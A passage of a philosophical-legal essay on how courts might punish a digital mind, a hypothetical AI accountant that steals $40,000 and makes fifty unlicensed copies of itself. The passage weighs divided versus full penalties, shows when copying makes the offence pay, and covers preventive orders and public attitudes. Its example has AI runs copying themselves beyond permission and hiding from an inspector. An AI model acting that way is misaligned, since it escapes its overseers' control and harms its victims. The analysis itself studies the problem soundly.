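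But the runs inside an A-corp can change while the debt stays. The run that planned the offence might move to another A-corp, leaving the others to work with what remains. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge another objection, that criminals could evade the law by switching identities. Suppose the March copy, which knew nothing of the plan, later joins the accountant's A-corp. It would share the $30,000 loss, and if the money ran out, it would stop running along with everyone else who depended on the account.

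For today's AI agents, this may not matter much. Arbel and colleagues defend the scheme as a practical way to shape behaviour that doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. If the runs feel nothing, fining a blameless one costs only the human owner. If they are digital minds, the same fine takes computing power from a mind that did nothing wrong, even though the A-corp owed the money.

A court that wanted to assign blame as well as debts could use the signatures to show that the accountant's key signed the command to start the copy at 9:10. The signatures would not settle whether the copy shares the blame, which depends on what the snapshot contained and on whether a mind can inherit a decision made before it existed.

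## One offender, fifty copies: what a sanction does and to whom

A court that decided the copy does share the blame would still have to choose a sentence, and a digital mind need not stop at one copy. Suppose that the accountant's command at 9:10 starts fifty copies, so that the inspector finds fifty-one runs that all remember giving it. The penalty for unlawful copying is a twenty-month ban on paid work. The court could do any of the following:

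- ban each of the fifty-one runs for the full twenty months, which makes 1,020 months in all
- share the twenty months equally, so that each run loses about twelve days
- ban the original for twenty months and let the copies go free
- take twenty months' pay from whatever money the runs hold in common.

Dividing the penalty equally among the runs, which Pummer calls Divided Desert, gives an offender a reason to copy itself. A murderer facing twenty years could make fifty copies before the trial, and each run would then serve less than five months. Giving every run the full penalty removes this incentive, but then fifty-one minds suffer for one decision. If the court sentences only the original, the accountant can delete the run at the shipping firm, and there will be nobody to sentence. A fine on the runs' shared money collects nothing if they have no money.

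### Partners in crime

Courts have long sentenced several people for one offence. *Sentencing Co-Offenders* (Guttel et al., 2022) begins with two people who together steal $1,000. Under American criminal law, each faces the penalty for stealing $1,000, even though each keeps only $500. Tort law, which makes people compensate those they harm, often lets the victim collect the whole $1,000 from either thief, but whatever one pays reduces what the other owes.

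Criminal law has long punished each offender in full instead of dividing one punishment among them. "There is no partnership in crime," the Tennessee Supreme Court declared in 1911, adding that one offender's fine could no more relieve the others than his imprisonment could. The federal sentencing guidelines apply the same rule to theft and fraud, where the sentence depends mainly on the total loss. Guttel and his co-authors cite a fraud case in which judges sentenced each of twenty-two defendants for the whole loss. In another case, a man who had sold fake insurance argued that he was to receive only a third of the proceeds, but the appeals court held that his share made no difference.

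Punishing every partner in a crime in full gives each one a reason to refuse. But when the accountant gave the command, only one mind could refuse. Sentencing its fifty copies to the full twenty months as well could strengthen the threat only if that mind cared about them. Once the copies are running, they can become partners in the ordinary way. If all fifty-one runs agree to hide from the inspector, they are partners in hiding because each has chosen to do it.

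Guttel and his co-authors defend the criminal rule for only some offences. They appeal to Jeremy Bentham's frugality principle, that a penalty should be no harsher than is needed to prevent the offence. If a year in prison is enough to deter someone from stealing $50,000, it should also deter each of two people who expect to split $100,000. They would therefore divide the penalty for theft according to each thief's share of the gains. They would keep the full penalty for each offender in crimes where one offender's gain takes nothing from another's. For example, if two defendants kill a witness who would have testified against both of them, each gets the whole benefit.

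The accountant's two offences fall on different sides of this distinction. The theft brings in $40,000 however many runs later share it. If the penalty is divided according to who holds the money, and the original keeps all of it, making fifty penniless copies does not shorten the original's sentence. Unlawful copying is more like killing the witness, because each extra copy brings in another salary without reducing the others. One penalty divided among all the runs would therefore be too weak.

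A retributivist might object that each thief intended the whole loss and so deserves the whole penalty. Guttel and his co-authors reply that this reasoning has "no limiting principle". If a crime carries five years, ten people who commit it together serve fifty years between them, and twenty serve a hundred. They also point out that American courts already divide punitive damages, whose purpose is mainly retributive. These damages usually can't exceed nine times the compensation, and when there are several wrongdoers, the cap applies to their combined total.

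The lack of a limit is tolerable for human gangs because each new member has to be recruited and agree to join. A digital offender could make a thousand copies of itself in an afternoon, none of whom had agreed to anything. The objection to multiplying the penalty is therefore much stronger for copies than for the thieves in the article.

### Debts and common funds

Pummer suggests that people who divide might split a debt. This fits the way luck already reduces what people owe, as when a creditor forgives a loan on a whim or a stranger offers to take it over. If the accountant stole $40,000 and then made fifty copies, and all 51 runs split the debt equally, each would owe the shipping firm about $784.

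That would be a bad arrangement for the firm if only the original had any money, because the firm would recover $784 and have to chase fifty penniless minds for the rest. The tort rule protects the firm better. In *Rochester v. Anderson*, an early Kentucky case, the judges observed that the victim of a joint wrong can be compensated only once. They also thought that making each wrongdoer liable for the full amount would discourage people with money from joining insolvent partners to avoid paying part of it. An accountant that made penniless copies of itself to reduce its share would be attempting the same thing.

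The two ideas are compatible if equal shares apply only to what the runs owe one another. The firm could then collect $40,000 from the original, which could ask the copies for their shares if they ever earned anything. A copy that received nothing from the theft could reasonably object to paying the whole sum. A court might limit its liability to whatever it took over from the accountant, as the law often does for heirs.

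A single fine on the runs' common account is harder to justify than a single compensation payment, because compensation repairs one loss, whereas a fine is a punishment. In *Caesar v. State*, a Texas appeals court reversed a judgment because it imposed one joint penalty on several defendants instead of a separate penalty on each. The Tennessee Supreme Court recognised exceptions for offences such as conspiracy and riot, which nobody can commit alone. Unlawful copying also involves two runs, but only one has to act, so it doesn't seem to fit those exceptions.

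A court could impose a single fine only by treating the fifty-one runs as one defendant or by fining a separate owner of the money, such as an A-corp. Taking back stipends or salaries that the runs should not have received would require neither, because each run would return what it had drawn.

### When splitting the penalty makes the offence pay

This invented example shows how these sentences affect an offender's calculations. Measured in months' pay, the ban costs each run 20, and each copy sends the original 1. The inspector has an even chance of discovering the copying, and if she finds one run she finds them all. The offender may be indifferent to its copies, or it may count their lost pay as its own.

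If there is one copy and each run gets the full penalty, an indifferent offender expects to gain 1 and lose 10, which is half of 20. An offender that cares about its copy expects to lose 20, because there are two runs to ban. If the two runs share one penalty, the indifferent offender expects to lose only 5 and the caring one 10. The table gives the expected profit for larger numbers of copies, with losses as negative numbers.

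| Copies | Indifferent offender, full penalty for each run | Indifferent offender, one shared penalty | Caring offender, full penalty for each run | Caring offender, one shared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | −4 | −19 | −9 |
| 3 | −7 | +0.5 | −37 | −7 |
| 11 | +1 | +10.2 | −109 | +1 |
| 50 | +40 | +49.8 | −460 | +40 |

Sharing the penalty weakens it for both kinds of offender. The caring offender expects to lose 10 in total however many copies it makes, while its gains keep growing, so it comes out ahead from the eleventh copy. The indifferent offender's own share of the penalty shrinks as it makes more copies, and it comes out ahead from the third. Choosing one run by lot and banning it for the full twenty months would have the same effect on an indifferent offender, because it would face a one in fifty-one chance of the ban.

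Giving every run the full penalty deters an offender that cares what happens to its copies, however many it makes, but one that doesn't care still comes out ahead once it makes eleven copies. The court would ban that offender's fifty copies for a total of 1,000 months without making the threat any stronger.

A shared penalty gives a mind that copies itself an advantage that joint burglars do not get. Guttel and his co-authors imagine a burglar who can gain $100 from a house, with a 10 percent chance of capture and a penalty of $800. He expects to gain $90 and lose $80. If the owner installs an alarm that takes two burglars to defeat, and they share both the loot and the penalty, each expects to gain $45 and lose $40. The crime is exactly as tempting as before, because each burglar's gain and penalty have both halved. When a mind copies itself, the penalty is divided but the total gain goes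 up.

More copies might also be easier to find, and gangs are easier to convict because members inform on one another. This helps less than one might expect. If each copy had an independent 50% chance of being discovered, and one discovery exposed them all, sharing would make the offence worthwhile from the fourth copy instead of the third.

A better answer is to make the penalty grow with the gain. Since the inspector discovers half of all offences, penalising the original by more than two months' pay per copy makes copying unprofitable on average, whether or not the offender cares about its copies. At three months per copy, the original alone would serve a 150-month ban for making fifty copies, compared with 1,020 months spread over all the runs if each served the full penalty. This fits the frugality principle and treats fifty unlawful copies as worse than one.

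The threat would fail against an offender that had nothing left to lose. The accountant might plan to wipe the original as soon as the copies were running, or it might already face a ban so long that another three months would not deter it. Only a threat to the copies could then deter the offender.

### Whether to care about one's copies

The caring offender in the example adds up the losses of all fifty-one runs. Philosophers disagree about whether a person who is about to divide should think this way.

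Pummer thinks a person about to divide should care about each successor as they would about their own future self, but that does not settle how to count harms to the successors together. Pummer calls someone "quasi-worse off" by a certain amount if they would have been worse off by that amount with only one successor. If Lefty and Righty each spend twenty years in prison, the killer is therefore quasi-worse off by twenty years, not forty.

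On this measure, a ban on all fifty-one runs counts as twenty months for the accountant. With an even chance of discovery, the threat would weigh 10 months, not the 510 that the caring offender in the example expects to lose, so punishing the copies would add nothing to the threat. A shared penalty would weigh only about 0.2 months. Pummer introduced the measure to compare punishments for people who fuse and did not apply it to threats, but it shows that an offender could care fully about every copy and still not be deterred by their number.

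The philosopher Jacob Ross argues in *Divided we fall* (2014) that dividing raises problems for ordinary ideas about self-interest, whichever theory of identity is true. In his main case, as Noonan describes it, someone whose whole life has been torture must choose between two operations. In Single Torture, surgeons keep the left half of the brain and replace the right half, and the resulting person suffers ten more years of torture. In Double Torture, the two halves go to two people, one of whom suffers ten more years and the other nine.

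Double Torture seems to have no advantage, since it only adds another victim. Someone who adds up their successors' suffering will agree, because nineteen years in total are worse than ten, but someone who averages it will prefer Double Torture, because an average of 9.5 years is better than ten. An offender who averaged a shared penalty would make the same mistake, thinking that copying itself fifty times had nearly abolished the penalty when the total was still 20.

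Ross argues that followers of David Lewis, who think there were two people all along, must average if they also think that people care above all about their own futures. In his version, a coin toss decides which half of the brain survives in the single case and who gets the longer torture in the double case. Before the toss, he says, the person choosing Double Torture faces an expected 9.5 years of torture and so has a selfish reason to choose it.

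Noonan replies that nobody in the story expects 9.5 years. On Lewis's view, neither of the two people sharing the body can yet use the word "I" to refer to just one of them. Each knows that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine. They don't know which half of the brain will go with the longer torture, but neither can wonder "will that be me?", so neither can assign the one-half chance of suffering longer that the 9.5-year figure requires.

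This reply is a reasonable defence of Lewis, but it leaves a legislator with a problem. If the law threatens every run, everyone taking part in the decision has something to fear. If it threatens only the copies, the accountant can think only that some of those taking part will lose twenty months and one will not. Noonan gives no rule for how much anyone should fear that. The woman in Sider's chamber, by contrast, would call it an even chance if there were one copy.

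Noonan also thinks the answer can change once the people have separated. In another of Ross's cases, Lefty suffers nine years of torture and Righty ten. Without the division, one person would have suffered for ten. Ross finds it absurd for Lefty to prefer the division, because all it did was add nine years of torture to the world. Noonan answers that Lefty can now think about himself alone, and nine years are better for him than ten. In the same way, a copy with a short share of the ban might be glad the accountant divided the penalty, even if the accountant had no good reason to want this beforehand.

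Adding across copies has its own difficulties. It leads towards Thornley's Repugnant Fission when applied to pleasant lives. Ross believes that Parfit's view, on which identity is not what matters, also has implausible results in some cases, and Noonan does not dispute this.

A threat's effect depends on what the offender actually cares about, not on what it should care about. A digital mind might agree with Pummer in argument and still treat its copies as strangers when it rented the computer. A court that banned fifty copies to deter their maker would be relying on a concern the maker might never have had.

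### Stopping the copies from copying

Each round of copying could double the number of runs, so an official might want to restrict the copies whether or not they share the blame. Besides the general rule against unlicensed runs, a preventive order could let an inspector see which computers the copies rent, or keep the copies away from hardware that nobody monitors.

The number of copies matters here even if it doesn't matter for blame. Fifty-one minds with the accountant's attitude to licences are fifty-one separate risks, so each must be kept away from unmonitored computers for the full period. The order is based on what each mind may do next, so it doesn't raise the question of whether one offence can call for fifty-one penalties.

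An official who claims to be preventing harm should accept limits that do not apply to punishment. She should choose the mildest measure that works, review it as the copy changes, and lift it when the risk has gone, even if blame remains. The public should also bear more of the cost. If a blameless copy loses work because of the measure, it has a good claim to compensation, as people in quarantine do.

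She should also treat similar risks alike. If she restricts the March copy on the rented computer, she has the same reason to restrict the charity's bookkeeper, which was made from the same file with a permit. She may have grounds to restrict only the March copy, such as evidence that ten months of honest work have changed the bookkeeper. Without such grounds, she is penalising the March copy for being made without a permit.

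Some preventive measures are severe. An official could pause all fifty copies until the trial, and they would feel nothing during the pause. But a copy that wakes up ten years later has lost its job and perhaps its friends, so a long pause needs far more justification than an inspection of its computers. Deleting the copies and every record of their states would stop them from copying themselves, but milder measures would too.

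Courts could also forbid a suspect to copy itself during an investigation, much as bail conditions can forbid a human suspect to leave the country. The suspect would then reach trial as a single mind, and the judge would not have to decide what to do with fifty copies.

### Fifty mistakes at once

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. Taken literally, this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only if the chance of guilt is above ten in eleven, or about 91 percent. The figure gives some idea of how sure a court should be before it punishes a copy, though Blackstone did not intend his remark as a formula.

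A court's doubts are normally about the facts, such as whether the witness saw the right man. Here everybody may agree on the facts, since the inspector can show when the accountant gave the command and what the snapshot contained. The doubt is whether a mind can be blamed for a decision that it remembers but that someone else may have made. Better evidence about the accountant won't remove that doubt, and after three centuries of argument about personal identity, 91 percent confidence in any answer would be hard to justify.

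The doubt also affects every copy in the same way, because the same argument for blame applies to all of them. Suppose a judge thinks there is an 80 percent chance that copies made during the command share the blame. If she punishes all fifty, she will punish either no innocents or fifty, although the expected number is ten. In ordinary courts, mistakes in different trials are largely independent, so one wrong verdict does not usually mean that forty-nine others are wrong too.

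A judge who can't resolve the doubt can still choose penalties that do less harm if she is wrong. She can refund a fine with interest, or lift a ban and compensate the copy for the months it lost. If somebody has stored the copy's state, she can reverse its deletion, which no court can do for a human being. She can't undo suffering, so a penalty meant to hurt requires the greatest confidence.

Hardly any punishment is free of risk to the innocent, as Pummer noted. This is a good reason to accept a small chance of convicting the wrong person when nothing else would deter a serious crime, but a weaker reason to punish copies for copying. If the original is still running, the judge can charge it for each copy, and on most theories of identity the original is the offender.

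### What people want from punishing an AI

Sentencing only the original could still leave victims dissatisfied. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Björn Ross (2025) review existing research on whether the public would want to punish AI systems that do harm. They found very little and call for much more. In experiments, people blame AI systems, though usually less than they blame humans for the same act.

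The most direct evidence comes from a survey by Gabriel Lima and colleagues. Respondents held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. But they doubted that punishment would work as retribution or keep a system from repeating its mistakes, and thought it could only reform the system. They were also mostly unwilling to let AI systems own assets or have independence, which Lima and colleagues consider necessary for punishment.

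Behaviour can differ from considered opinion. In a 2004 experiment by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, people who received an unfair share of some money from a computer gave up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's. They admitted afterwards that money means nothing to a computer.

Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes somebody but the victims still feel that nobody has answered for the harm. Fining a developer may not help a victim who blames the AI. Deleting the AI may not help either, if people don't think deletion harms it. They point out that wrecking a self-driving car seems more like punishment than deleting a copy of a program, but people in one study hesitated to switch off a robot that said it was afraid of the dark.

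Ungless and colleagues also ask who the accused would be if an AI were spread across several places or existed in different versions, but they leave the question for later research. Researchers could use the accountant's case to study it, by asking people whether a twenty-month ban for the original would satisfy them or whether they would also want the fifty copies banned. The answers would help a government foresee public anger, but they would not be evidence that any of the copies had done wrong.
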